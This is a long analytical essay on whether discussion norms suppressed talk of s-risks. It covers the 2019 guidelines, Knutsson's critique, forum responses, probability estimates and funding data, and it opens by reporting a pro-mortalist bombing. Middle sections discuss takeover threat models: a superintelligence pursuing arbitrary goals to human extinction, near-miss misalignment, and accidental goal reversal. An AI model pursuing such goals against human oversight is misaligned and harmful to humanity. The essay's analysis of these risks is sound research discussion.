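On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called the attack an act of terrorism.

Investigators linked the man to writings and recordings that expressed *pro-mortalism*, the view that beings who can suffer are better off dying because death spares them future suffering. This view goes further than *anti-natalism*, which holds only that bringing new beings into existence is wrong. In June federal agents arrested a second man and accused him of supplying materials for the bomb. He died in custody later that month, before he could be tried.

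The attacker's views and choice of target make an ideological motive likely, but he also appears to have been grieving for a close friend, which may have contributed. Nobody can now ask him how much each factor mattered.

This case resembles the foundation's worry much more closely than the Zizian killings do. The man who attacked the fertility clinic apparently thought that life contained too much suffering to be worth starting. His attack shows that someone with this kind of pessimism can turn to violence. But he seems to have found his ideas in online anti-natalist and pro-mortalist circles, and there is no public evidence that he had read about s-risks or had any contact with effective altruism. The 2019 guidelines asked a small group of writers to change how they wrote, and he probably did not read those writers.

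Neither case shows how many attacks the guidelines prevented. Suppose that, without them, writing about s-risks would have led to one violent attack every 20 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the seven years after publication would then be about 70%. If the guidelines halved the rate, the chance would be about 84%. Seven years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the guidelines work.

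The case for the guidelines has to rest on how little they ask of writers. Adding context to a vivid passage or citing a good counterargument takes little effort, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of violence could justify it. Withholding an argument about how the future might go is a bigger sacrifice, and it does nothing about the pessimistic material that people can already find elsewhere. Somebody who reads that material needs a reason not to act on it. A public essay by a writer who shares their concern about suffering and explains why violence would probably create more of it might reach them, while a PDF sent to a few researchers would not.

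## The case against the norms: private agreements and one-sided debate

The foundation at first circulated the guidelines themselves in private, and their sharpest critic received them that way. Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, had worked on s-risks at the Foundational Research Institute, the foundation's research arm. When the foundation showed him the two documents in July 2019, he objected and asked the institute to take his name off its website. On 16 October Knutsson (2019) published a long essay on problems in effective altruism, which he revised until 2022.

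### The argument from open inquiry

Knutsson's most serious charge is that, around the time the foundation received a large grant, the guidelines privately interfered with debate over whether the future will probably contain more bad than good. Philosophers disagree about this, and no experiment can settle it. The best anyone can do is let some people argue for the claim as well as they can and let others attack their arguments.

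Beckstead's role makes the charge more serious. He had argued in his doctoral thesis that if humanity may survive for millions of years or longer, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He then helped investigate the $1 million grant to the foundation. Meanwhile, the foundation was discouraging writers from defending roughly the opposite view and suggesting that they cite his thesis. The objection doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith, and Knutsson said he ascribed no malicious intentions to the foundation's staff.

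The guidelines also covered scholarly publications, and the foundation sent them to people it did not employ. Readers of a philosophy article normally assume that the author chose its arguments and references on their merits, and they have no way of finding out whether the author was following a private document. Knutsson thought a university employee should not endorse guidelines like these.

### What Knutsson could document

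The September 2019 version of the guidelines, which Knutsson quoted at length, confirms much of what he said about their content, including the advice to leave out how bad the future could be overall. On moral questions, Vollmer and colleagues suggested works by seven authors, five of whom had written or endorsed Beckstead's companion document.

Their passage on risky content also links to Knutsson's own paper, "The World Destruction Argument", apparently as an example. The paper addresses the familiar objection that *negative utilitarianism*, the view that people should only try to reduce suffering, would approve of destroying the world. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar problem, since it seems to approve of killing everyone if happier beings would take their place. To answer people who associate pessimistic ethics with violence, he had to discuss the idea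 that worried the foundation.

In some places the document is milder than Knutsson's essay suggests. Vollmer and colleagues left the choice of references to the writer's judgement and warned that some of their suggestions might not suit academic work. Knutsson suspected that the July version had used stronger wording, but he no longer had access to it and the foundation would not give him a copy.

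Other parts of his case rest on messages from Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's two executive directors. When Torges sent the documents on 18 July, he called them a "coordinated effort" and wrote that the foundation would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He expected to gain more than he gave up, because more widely read texts would reflect the foundation's concerns. The foundation had already commented on important material at 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by Toby Ord.

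This message goes further than the guidelines in one respect. Vollmer and colleagues wanted people to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, but Torges expected the foundation to do less to promote s-risks as a topic.

On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper, which a journal had recently accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, partly because the journal was already copy-editing it, and Torges let the matter drop. Colleagues often make such suggestions, and Knutsson had not much minded when someone else proposed a change after acceptance, but he minded this one because he thought Torges was acting on an understanding with Beckstead, who would have liked the paper edited or not published at all. Torges's message doesn't show that Beckstead knew about the paper.

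The same day, Torges asked if he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson felt unable to endorse the guidelines as an academic, "similar to GPI's reservations". GPI was the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford University. Torges didn't explain GPI's reservations, and his remark about them is second-hand.

However, it does fit the two documents. Vollmer and colleagues named seven organisations that Beckstead hoped to influence, and five of them endorsed his guidelines. The Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, both part of Oxford University, did not. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, endorsed the guidelines only in his own name. Perhaps both institutes thought that a university body should not endorse rules about what its researchers write.

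### What he reported or inferred

The evidence for some of the incidents depends on Knutsson's account of conversations. He had told Torges about a seminar at which a philosophy professor would argue that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson did not know what Torges had said, and wrote that a warning about how extremists might take the argument would have been fine. The incident shows that the foundation was willing to contact an academic about a seminar, but not that it tried to silence anybody.

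In September Jonas Vollmer, the other executive director, told Knutsson that he had spoken to someone who was about to post a question on the EA Forum. The question quoted Knutsson's paper and was about "replacement" thought experiments, in which happier beings replace those alive now. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if its author had framed it in terms of "world destruction". The post went up, so his remark is evidence only of what he was prepared to do.

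Knutsson also wrote that someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. If true, this is the most damaging detail in the essay, because it ties an academic's income to his conclusions. Knutsson didn't name the person or quote any message.

His claim about the grant is weaker. He gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. The guidelines came before the grant, but that would be true whether they were a condition of it or Open Philanthropy simply liked what the foundation was already doing.

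Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the only motive. He wrote that Beckstead, Ord, Bostrom and William MacAskill had all helped to promote moral theories that seem to permit terrible acts for the sake of a better far future. If they feared that philosophy could lead to killing, he saw no reason for them to worry mainly about pessimists. Beckstead's document partly answers this objection, because he warned writers on extinction about naive consequentialism too. But he did not ask them to stop saying that the future could be immensely valuable, whereas the foundation asked pessimists to say less about the future itself.

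Knutsson also suggested that Beckstead may have used the grant to spread his own ethical views and suppress competing ones. Knutsson had some evidence that Beckstead influenced the guidelines. A manager told him that the foundation had worked on the project with Beckstead, and he gathered from a conversation that Beckstead had been involved in the part about a negative future. Both reports are second-hand, and neither shows Beckstead's motive.

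He saw the guidelines as part of an older pattern. A syllabus from the Centre for Effective Altruism listed seven texts on the far future, none by a philosopher with a pessimistic view of population ethics. He complained of similar gaps in reading lists from 2016 and 2017. Guidelines written in 2019 cannot have caused these gaps. If anything, Beckstead's document might have helped to correct such omissions.

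### The answers he received

On 31 October, Knutsson (2019) asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, openly or tacitly, and whether Beckstead had tried to influence their content. In a second message, he asked whether the organisation had ever encouraged a grantee not to write favourably about the idea that the future will be bad overall. A communications officer replied to both that the organisation had nothing to add beyond the grant page.

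Torges first told Knutsson that he could not share further information, and then that the foundation was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. Knutsson paraphrased all these replies because nobody had answered his request to publish them.

Open Philanthropy said openly on the grant page that it wanted to influence how its grantees approached the subject, but the page doesn't mention the guidelines. The foundation's staff reviewed the page before publication, so both organisations had a chance to disclose the connection.

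Open Philanthropy called openness a core value, and the foundation said on its website that it strove for full transparency. By those standards, a yes-or-no question about the conditions of a grant deserved an answer, though declining to answer a hostile critic isn't an admission.

### The forum's reaction

Someone shared the essay on the EA Forum under the title *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, and most commenters disliked it. One wrote that guidelines against encouraging people to try to end the world seemed very reasonable, and that teachers often build a syllabus from their own work and that of people who agree with them. Another thought it normal for organisations to set ethical standards for conducting and sharing research.

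They were harsher about his methods. Knutsson had made little attempt to verify his claims or let the people he accused reply, and he had published private messages. He had also included accusations about one philosopher's CV and another's use of a ghostwriter, which have nothing to do with discussion norms, and had to correct one of these accusations. A user who generally favoured public criticism of effective altruist organisations thought a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable.

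An anonymous user defended Knutsson, arguing that academics are supposed to represent fairly the views they reject. The user was mainly defending Knutsson's complaint about a 2013 essay in which Ord attacked negative utilitarianism. Another commenter, who leaned towards that theory, also disliked the essay for ignoring good arguments on the other side, but did not think it was dishonest of Ord to write it.

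Knutsson wrote in his defence that he feared for his safety, did not have time to investigate everything, and could not have taken the answers at face value. He conceded it was fair to say that one should do such work properly or not at all, but thought he might then never have written the essay.

The critics were right about the methods, and the claims that rest only on Knutsson's impressions deserve little weight. Their defence of the guidelines is less convincing because it addresses only part of what the foundation asked. Almost everyone agrees that writers should not encourage people to end the world, but Knutsson was objecting to a broader request not to promote the view that the future will probably be bad. A person can hold that view and oppose all violence.

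The complaint about private messages is harder to judge. Publishing them was a breach of trust, but without them outsiders would have known much less about how the foundation applied the guidelines. When the foundation released both documents that December, it said some community members had asked for transparency.

### An unequal exchange

Michael St. Jules, an EA Forum user, was glad to learn of Beckstead's document that December. From what he had heard before, the foundation seemed to be giving up a lot for grants and little else. He still thought the exchange was unequal. In his view, people who want to prevent extinction should already think that astronomical suffering would be terrible, so they give up little by mentioning it, whereas suffering-focused writers would be undermining their own values.

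The two documents can be compared directly:

| Subject | What Vollmer and colleagues asked of suffering-focused writers | What Beckstead asked of writers on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Bad futures | Describe practical ways to reduce s-risks, and leave out how bad the whole future could be | Acknowledge that the future could go badly even if humanity survives |
| Their own values | Include some of the best arguments against them | Point out assumptions that the other side might reject |
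| The other side's writing | Consider citing it | Read it |
| Moral uncertainty | Consider emphasising it | Mention it |

The comparison mostly supports St. Jules, especially in the second row. A writer who says "I assume that creating many happy generations is very valuable" tells readers that someone might disagree, but gives no reasons for disagreeing. Vollmer and colleagues wanted their writers to give those reasons too.

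St. Jules asked whether Beckstead had mentioned suffering-focused positions such as negative utilitarianism or the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. Beckstead's document mentions neither position.

Vollmer replied that in both documents, writers were asked to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered most to the other side, while representing their own views honestly. He also thought effective altruists would find suffering-focused ethics more convincing if its supporters argued for it in a nuanced and balanced way. The foundation's recent workshops and early drafts had received far more engagement than its older writing, and most of the people it had asked liked the guidelines. His point about persuasion is plausible, but if including the best objections makes a case more convincing, writers on extinction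 would benefit from doing it too, and Beckstead did not ask them to.

St. Jules partly changed his mind. Some writers on extinction expect far more happiness to outweigh any suffering, so discussing s-risks might be a bigger concession for them than he had first supposed. He had said from the start that the arrangement could help suffering-focused people overall, by winning attention for their practical concerns and attracting staff and donors. It would look like a loss to anyone who cared mainly about spreading suffering-focused values. He suggested that two organisations might divide the work, with the foundation concentrating on s-risks and another promoting suffering-focused ethics.

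He also asked how far the restraint extended. Vollmer thought it would be fine to argue against prioritizing extinction risks, but said that whether someone could advocate voluntary human extinction depended on the framing and context. In a later discussion, St. Jules pointed out that the written guidelines rule out some ways of making even the first argument. An obvious reason to put less effort into preventing extinction is that the future might be bad, and the foundation had recommended leaving that out. Even so, he was not sure the guidelines were a mistake overall.

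### Arguing for suffering-focused ethics in public

Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann soon founded the second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, which argues publicly for suffering-focused ethics and for work on s-risks.

In *New book — “Suffering-Focused Ethics”* (2020), Vinding wrote that effective altruists discussed their basic values surprisingly little, although those values determine what they work on. One of his guesses about the cause was that people considered such discussion uncooperative. He thought that marginalizing suffering-focused people would be counterproductive, because those within effective altruism are unusually cooperative and careful compared with others who share their values, and can steer the others away from naive ideas.

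If he is right, the foundation's fear of violence is also a reason for openness. A pessimist who finds nobody in effective altruism willing to discuss the value of the future can discuss it with people elsewhere, who may be less likely to object to violence.

In *The dismal dismissal of suffering-focused views*, Vinding (2022) collected remarks from critics who called these views "crazy", "transparently silly" or worse, often without addressing the arguments for them. He argued that such language makes people reluctant to endorse the views in public. An acquaintance of his felt unwelcome in effective altruism after hearing another participant in an introductory course sneer at antinatalism.

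Ord and MacAskill, two of the people Vinding criticised, had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. Ord's remarks came from his 2013 essay, which preceded the guidelines. But MacAskill co-wrote an introductory website on utilitarianism that was online in 2022. According to Vinding, the website called the idea that an empty world would be better than a populated one a "perverse conclusion" and cited none of the philosophers who defend it. Beckstead had asked for more care than that, at least in writing on the long-term future. Vinding chose his examples to make a point, so they don't show how common such treatment is. But they do suggest that other writers needed a reminder about balance more than suffering-focused writers did.

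Vinding did not ask critics to hold back, even from strong criticism. He wanted them to describe the views accurately and answer the arguments.

A blog post on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essay contest* page gives another reason to speak openly. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everybody can see the emperor is naked, but nobody says so because they don't know the others see it too. Private circulation may have a similar effect, because a researcher who receives a pessimistic paper as a confidential PDF can't tell how many others find it convincing and may assume that hardly anyone does.

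Open discussion doesn't have to be reckless. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) reprints Vinding's complaint alongside an essay on why altruists should be cooperative. Baumann published a book on s-risks in 2022, with a free PDF, hoping to interest more effective altruists in preventing them. He wrote it because the subject was neglected and had no comprehensive introduction, not because anyone had suppressed it.

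### Which objections survive publication

Publishing the guidelines dealt with much of the complaint about secrecy. Anyone can now read what the foundation asked for and disagree with it, as St. Jules did. But readers still can't tell which articles followed the guidelines unless the authors say so, which they could do in one sentence in the acknowledgements.

The accusation that the foundation suppressed suffering-focused ethics in general looks too strong. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) stayed online and was last updated in August 2019, a month after the grant. The foundation also partly funded Vinding while he was writing his book, although parts of the book explain where he disagrees with the foundation's approach. Knutsson kept publishing, and *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) makes the case for these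 views to a general audience.

However, these works are mainly about values, while the foundation's restraint applied most directly to the forecast that the future will probably be bad. Discouraging people from arguing for that forecast leaves readers with filtered evidence, even if the rule is public. A narrower rule would have let writers defend the forecast as long as they also explained why violence would make things worse.

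An academic who believes that future funding depends on avoiding a certain conclusion has a reason to avoid it, whatever the guidelines say about honesty, and may never start the paper. Knutsson expected few people to speak publicly about such problems, because they could lose jobs or grants by doing so. A funder may reasonably prefer grantees who communicate carefully, and Open Philanthropy said that it did, but it could have removed much of the doubt by saying whether the grant had depended on the guidelines.

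## The view that these outcomes get little attention because they are unlikely or hard to prevent

People who work on AI risk may say little about outcomes worse than extinction because they think these outcomes are improbable or see no good way to prevent them. If so, the discussion norms explain little of why they say so little. 80,000 Hours gives both reasons in its 2022 profile *'S-risks'*. It guesses that such outcomes are much less likely than extinction, which is partly why it focuses on extinction. It also knows of fewer high-impact ways to work on s-risks than on its top priorities. In July 2026 it still listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", not its core problems.

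Other people gave their reasons in replies to *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a forum post written some time after GPT-4's release in 2023. Its author, whom other users call Dawn, thinks preventing s-risks from AI should be the top priority and wanted to know why so few people agree. Only a few people chose to reply, and some were guessing at other people's reasons.

### Why vast suffering would need a special cause

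A superintelligent AI with an arbitrary goal would probably have no use for minds, whether happy or suffering. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, it would use up the matter and energy that people need to live, and humanity would die out. An outcome worse than extinction needs some further cause, such as an AI whose goals involve minds in the wrong way. This is why Yudkowsky considers such outcomes much less likely than extinction.

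One commenter on Dawn's post said that very good and very bad futures each make up a tiny fraction of what an AI with a random goal might create. The commenter added that powerful people and organisations are trying to bring about a very good future, while hardly anyone is aiming for a terrible one. Another commenter could see no realistic scenario in which an AI would want to cause suffering, and doubted that it would cause much by accident.

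80,000 Hours considers a similar argument, that s-risks might be low because living things generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. But it notes that life has not clearly improved over history. It adds that a flourishing future may be harder to achieve than a terrible one, because it might need justice and beauty as well as happiness, while a terrible future needs only a great deal of suffering.

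The argument from arbitrary goals is strongest if developers have almost no control over the goals AI systems develop. But developers train these systems on human writing and human judgements, which pushes them towards goals that involve people. This makes good outcomes more likely, but it also makes it less safe to assume that the systems will be indifferent to minds.

### Why prevention looks hard

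An AI that does what people want will neither wipe them out nor fill the universe with suffering, since almost nobody wants either. Work on alignment might therefore reduce both dangers. The commenter who compared good and bad futures was worried about s-risks but thought preventing them required much the same insights as preventing extinction.

Gloor, who has worked on s-risks for years, admits that he and others began this research in an unusual way, with the kind of outcome that would be worst by their values, and then looked for ways it might happen. People who search for reasons to worry are prone to confirmation bias. If they pick the most alarming of many scenarios, they will also tend to pick one whose danger they have overestimated. Preventing an s-risk would also require predicting what happens after AI has transformed the world, and Gloor thinks the grounds for expecting to succeed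 at this are very fragile.

Dawn is more optimistic because preventing s-risks only requires avoiding some extreme outcomes, while alignment has to hit a small target. At a shooting range, it is likewise easier to avoid hitting the other people than to hit the bullseye. Dawn also expects rational AI systems to adopt any good method of avoiding conflict, because they would all gain from it. One example is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have kept their promises, so that two people who don't trust each other can trade instead of fighting.

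A commenter pointed out a weakness in this argument. If all intelligent systems would want such a method, they could presumably invent it themselves, and nobody would need to work on it now. The research matters only if some systems would fail to avoid conflict and people can learn to build ones that would avoid it. Another user agreed but still considered AI conflict a top priority, because some rational systems would not avoid it by default. Dawn replied that there may be several good ways to reach an agreement, each favouring a different side, so the sides could fail to agree on which to use.

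Someone else suggested that many people have no way to contribute. A nurse who reads a book about AI might need another degree to help, and research organisations turn away most qualified applicants. But this obstacle applies to work on extinction too, so it doesn't explain why s-risks get less attention.

### Published probability estimates

People who call s-risks unlikely rarely say how unlikely. Many give a "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to disaster, but this figure often combines extinction with better or worse outcomes. When a LessWrong user asked for published estimates of s-risks relative to extinction, one commenter replied in detail and suggested further reading but gave no number. The commenter saw no consensus but thought many people considered s-risks very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment.

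Dawn's post contains one of the few numerical estimates of how likely s-risks are. Dawn gave a 90% chance to a multipolar takeoff, in which several powerful AI systems emerge at about the same time, and guessed that s-risks were 1% to 10% as likely as such a takeoff. Multiplying these figures gives 0.9% to 9%, but Dawn settled on a wider range of 0.1% to 10% for the period until shortly after the first superintelligence.

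Others have compared the likelihoods without giving numbers. Max Daniel, for example, argued in a 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

| Source | Date | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | 2017 | AI outcomes worse than quickly killing everyone | A much smaller target than extinction |
| Daniel | 2017 | S-risks | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI |
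| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Outcomes worse than extinction | Very low, and much lower than extinction |
| *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* | 2023 or later | S-risks until shortly after the first superintelligence, with no precise definition | 0.1% to 10% |

DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but also gives no number. Because the available estimates are few and based on different definitions, an average of them would be meaningless.

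Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could contain far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far, which could count as an s-risk under the older definition.

How much attention these outcomes deserve depends not only on their probability but also on how bad they are and how hard they are to prevent. Suppose extinction is 100 times as likely as an outcome worse than extinction. Someone who wants to reduce expected harm should still prioritize the worse outcome if it is more than 100 times as bad and equally easy to prevent. If it is also 100 times as hard to prevent, it has to be more than 10,000 times as bad to take priority.

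People differ enormously in how they weigh suffering against happiness. Dawn would want about ten years of extreme bliss in exchange for one second of extreme suffering, a ratio of roughly 300 million to one, but found that the ratio changed a lot with the scenario. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could accept the same probabilities and reasonably work on preventing extinction instead.

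### Conflict, malice and many small risks

Vast suffering needs a special cause, and conflict, malice and accidents could each be one. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that although each route may be improbable, there are many of them, so the total risk is too high to neglect. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 0.5% probability, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

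The routes may not be independent, though. Several require digital minds that can suffer, so they would all be impossible if no computer program can feel anything. The total also depends on the probability given to each route, and 0.5% is as hard to justify as any other small number.

One of Dawn's commenters pointed out that a threat to create suffering would not influence an AI that cares only about paperclips. Such threats work only on a target that cares about suffering, such as a human or an AI that partly shares human values. Dawn agreed, and worried that AI systems might end up almost but not completely aligned.

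Malice is a problem even if alignment succeeds in the narrow sense of making an AI obey its owner. The detailed LessWrong reply expresses particular worry about a sadistic person controlling an obedient superintelligence. Such people are rare, but research on obedience alone would not help, because the AI would be doing what it was told.

### How partial success could raise the risk

DiGiovanni warned that partial progress on alignment might make near misses more likely. This makes them the most difficult case for anyone who expects alignment work to prevent s-risks.

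In the invented example below, one near miss in ten leads to an outcome worse than extinction, and no other failure does.

| Progress on alignment | Goals far from human values | Near miss | Success | Outcome worse than extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Little | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Partial | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Thorough | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.5% |

Partial progress makes both success and the worst outcome four times as likely. Further progress brings the risk of the worst outcome back down. Nobody knows whether the real probabilities follow this pattern. The 2019 OpenAI bug shows that developers can reverse a system's goal by mistake, but it doesn't show how often they would do so with a powerful system or how often they would fail to notice.

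Yudkowsky's answer on Arbital is to keep AI designs far from such errors by never giving early systems a full description of human values. He thinks this distance is possible for outcomes worse than extinction, but accepts that it is impossible for extinction itself, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it after a small change. He compares the extinction case to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34, whose design is very close to one that gets −34. Engineers don't worry much about the resemblance and just try to prevent the error.

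He also considered adding a decoy to the AI's goals, similar to Baumann's surrogate goal. The AI would treat some harmless event, such as a certain number being written on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If an error reversed its goals, it would fill the universe with such pieces of paper. But the AI would recognize that the only reason anyone would have to cause this event is that the AI was trying to avoid it, so it would remove the decoy from any successor it built.

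Yudkowsky preferred to limit what the AI learns. People labelling examples could, for instance, give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. One reader objected that an AI trained this way would have no basis for choosing death over something worse if it ever had to pick one. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since learning that someone wants to avoid pain requires comparing pain with its absence.

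The second reader's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2017. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about things that people fear, so designers can't rely on a model lacking this knowledge. But a model can have the knowledge without having goals based on it, so designers could still try to keep the two separate.

### Who is best placed to work on the problem

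Gloor thinks some alignment researchers could do more about s-risks than the people who now specialise in them. The specialists mostly chose the subject because of their moral views, but the most promising measures often require understanding how advanced AI systems work and how developers train them.

He responds to the difficulty of forecasting by arguing that agents tend to keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change, so someone who influences the goals of the first very powerful AI systems might have a fairly predictable effect on the distant future. His suggestions include following Yudkowsky's separation principle, training early systems not to reason about distant superintelligences, and avoiding systems with malevolent tendencies or with little to lose from a conflict.

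Gloor addresses his argument to researchers who like to think about how the whole future might unfold, not to those who prefer to specialise in one technical problem. They would have to consider what other work they would give up, whether s-risks matter enough on their own moral views, and whether anything useful can be done yet. He allows that it may be too early, in which case they should watch for opportunities. If the problem stayed intractable even for the best-placed people, he would no longer argue that it deserves significant attention.

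He rejects the idea that alignment research already covers the problem. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still try to influence what kind of misaligned AI results. He finds it hard to tell whether additional alignment work raises or lowers s-risks, partly because AI companies would try to align their systems anyway. He therefore recommends combining alignment research with measures aimed specifically at s-risks, so that together they lower those risks.

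This is a convincing reply to people who dismiss s-risks because they expect alignment to prevent them, but it is weaker evidence that prevention is possible, since Gloor mostly identifies promising directions and the people who might explore them.

### Low estimates and limited discussion

People who call these outcomes very unlikely have mostly had to rely on published arguments, while the Center on Long-Term Risk kept much of its research private. One of Dawn's commenters warned that even publishing game-theory simulations of conflict could be very dangerous. If researchers withhold such work, outsiders can't use it to judge how likely an s-risk is or how easy it would be to prevent. Low estimates made without that work are not evidence that withholding it did no harm. 80,000 Hours itself says that the lack of research makes the probability hard to know.

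Low estimates are not evidence of suppression either. If these outcomes really are very unlikely, well-informed people would say so with or without discussion norms. Yudkowsky published his argument that they are a small target, and anyone can assess it without seeing a private document.

The reasons people give may also be incomplete. A LessWrong user wrote that past trauma made s-risks frightening to think about, and suspected that a few alignment researchers avoided the subject for similar reasons, which would be separate from the norms and from any belief that s-risks are unlikely.

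One could compare the estimates of people who have read the unpublished research with those of similar people who have not. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because people who ask to see this research are often already worried.

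## Did the norms change how the field weighs these outcomes?

There is little evidence that discussion norms made the field give much less weight to outcomes worse than extinction, but nobody has collected the data that could rule this out. S-risks get a tiny share of AI safety funding, which would probably be true under any of the proposed explanations. It would be more useful to know how that share has changed, whether writers the norms don't reach are equally silent, and what people think after hearing the private arguments.

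### Distortion and filtered evidence

Distortion is a gap between the weight people give these outcomes and the weight they would give them after hearing all the arguments. The weight of an outcome is its probability multiplied by its badness. People who have heard every argument may still disagree because they compare suffering and happiness differently, which isn't distortion. A small literature isn't distortion either if the missing essays would have changed nobody's mind.

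Distortion is a serious problem when probabilities are small. In the invented example below, extinction has a probability of 10% and a badness of 1, and a worse outcome has a badness of 20.

| Probability of the worse outcome | Weight of the worse outcome | Weight of extinction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The worse outcome counts for twice as much as extinction at a probability of 1%, but only a fifth as much at 0.1%. A tenfold error in a small probability therefore reverses the ranking, and errors of this size are easy to make. Dawn's estimate for s-risks alone spanned a hundredfold range.

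Filtered evidence can produce such an error. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some danger is real. If it is real, researchers have an 80% chance of finding a strong argument for it. If it isn't, they still have a 20% chance of finding an argument that looks strong. The reader searches and finds nothing.

If researchers publish everything they find, their silence is reassuring, and the reader should lower the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 20%. If they withhold every argument of this kind, they would be silent whether or not the danger was real, so the reader should stay at 50%. If they withhold half, the reader should lower the probability to 40%.

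A reader who knows about the filter can therefore correct for it by staying at 50%, rather than dropping to 20% on the mistaken assumption that researchers publish everything. But the reader still doesn't know what the researchers found. If they found a strong argument and withheld it, the reader has reasoned correctly but is still 30 percentage points below the 80% that the full evidence supports.

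Readers interested in s-risks know that some information is withheld, because the 2019 guidelines are public and the Center on Long-Term Risk says it keeps some research private, but they don't know how much it withholds or whether that material would raise or lower the priority they give s-risks. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), much of its research on when and how to intervene against s-risks remains non-public. Part of this research concerns how well-meant interventions could make things worse. Someone who read all of it might decide that s-risks are harder to prevent than they had thought, and give them a lower priority.

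### What each explanation predicts

The possible causes of the silence lead to partly different predictions. In the table, "reluctance" means avoiding a subject because it is frightening or embarrassing.

| Explanation | S-risk work compared with AI safety as a whole | Books, reports and surveys | People who hear the private arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion norms | Falls behind once the norms are in place | People close to the norms write less about s-risks than others do | Give s-risks more weight |
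| Unlikely or hard to prevent | Small throughout | Most people leave s-risks out or briefly explain why they are unlikely | Mostly keep their views |
| Reluctance | Small throughout | Most people leave s-risks out, wherever they work | Give s-risks more weight, if they are willing to listen |

Beckstead's guidelines should have had the opposite effect from the foundation's. If they worked, the organisations that endorsed them would have mentioned s-risks more often after 2019.

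The most direct test would be to count publications on s-risks before and after 2015, when the ban on discussing the basilisk ended, and before and after 2019, when the foundation wrote its guidelines. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

The results would also be hard to interpret. Before it wrote the guidelines, the foundation had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks. It did so in response to feedback from other effective altruists, though it also considered the research more pressing. A fall in the number of essays around 2019 could therefore be due to that decision rather than the guidelines.

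The foundation also struggled to finish its work. In its review of 2019, it said it was satisfied with its internal drafts but had fallen short by producing too little to publish or even share with peers. Some essays may have been missing simply because nobody finished them.

### Money and staff

The Center on Long-Term Risk has the longest financial record of work on s-risks. Volunteers started the center in July 2013, while LessWrong's ban was still in force. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from its page in the Charity Commission's register of charities in England and Wales.

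| Year | Spending | Staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2013 | None | Volunteers |
| 2014 | $28,422 | Not given |
| 2020 | $994,000 (budget of the whole foundation) | 7.4 full-time posts (planned) |
| 2022 | £1.72 million | Not given |
| 2023 | £2.01 million | Not given |
| 2024 | £2.36 million (about $3 million) | 17 employees |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. The 2020 budget also paid for projects unrelated to s-risks, such as raising money from professional poker players, and some of the 17 employees in 2024 may have worked part-time. Still, staff numbers grew by a factor of about 2.3 in four years.

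In a 2025 count of AI safety organisations, technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, staff numbers grow by a factor of about 2.1 in four years, so the centre roughly kept pace with technical AI safety while following the guidelines for at least three of those years. This counts against the idea that the norms stifled work on s-risks. However, the centre might have grown faster without the guidelines, or more slowly, since the foundation expected them to attract funders.

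Estimates for the whole field are less encouraging. The same count put the number of people working on AI safety, including policy and advocacy, at about 1,100 in 2025, compared with an estimated 400 in 2022. In 2022, 80,000 Hours counted fewer than 50 people working on s-risks, which could have been as much as an eighth of the field. If the number is still below 50, it is now less than a twentieth.

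These headcounts are rough. The 2025 count included only five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, although the center's accounts for the previous year listed 17 employees. Readers also pointed out that the count missed many academics and Chinese research groups, and overestimated some policy institutes where only part of the staff works on the subject. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of around 1,000 people for alignment and control alone.

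The difference in money is much larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated in November 2026, lists grants by the field's main funders. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, and the listed funders together gave about $566 million, with some money counted twice. The centre spent about $3 million in 2024, roughly 0.5% of that total. The comparison omits the Center for Reducing Suffering and people who work on s-risks elsewhere, but it also omits AI companies' own spending on safety.

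In the earlier example, if funders divided their money strictly by weight and a worse outcome was 20 times as bad as extinction, a 0.5% share would match a probability of about one in 40,000. The table's probability of 0.1% is about 40 times higher and would give the worse outcome about a sixth of the money.

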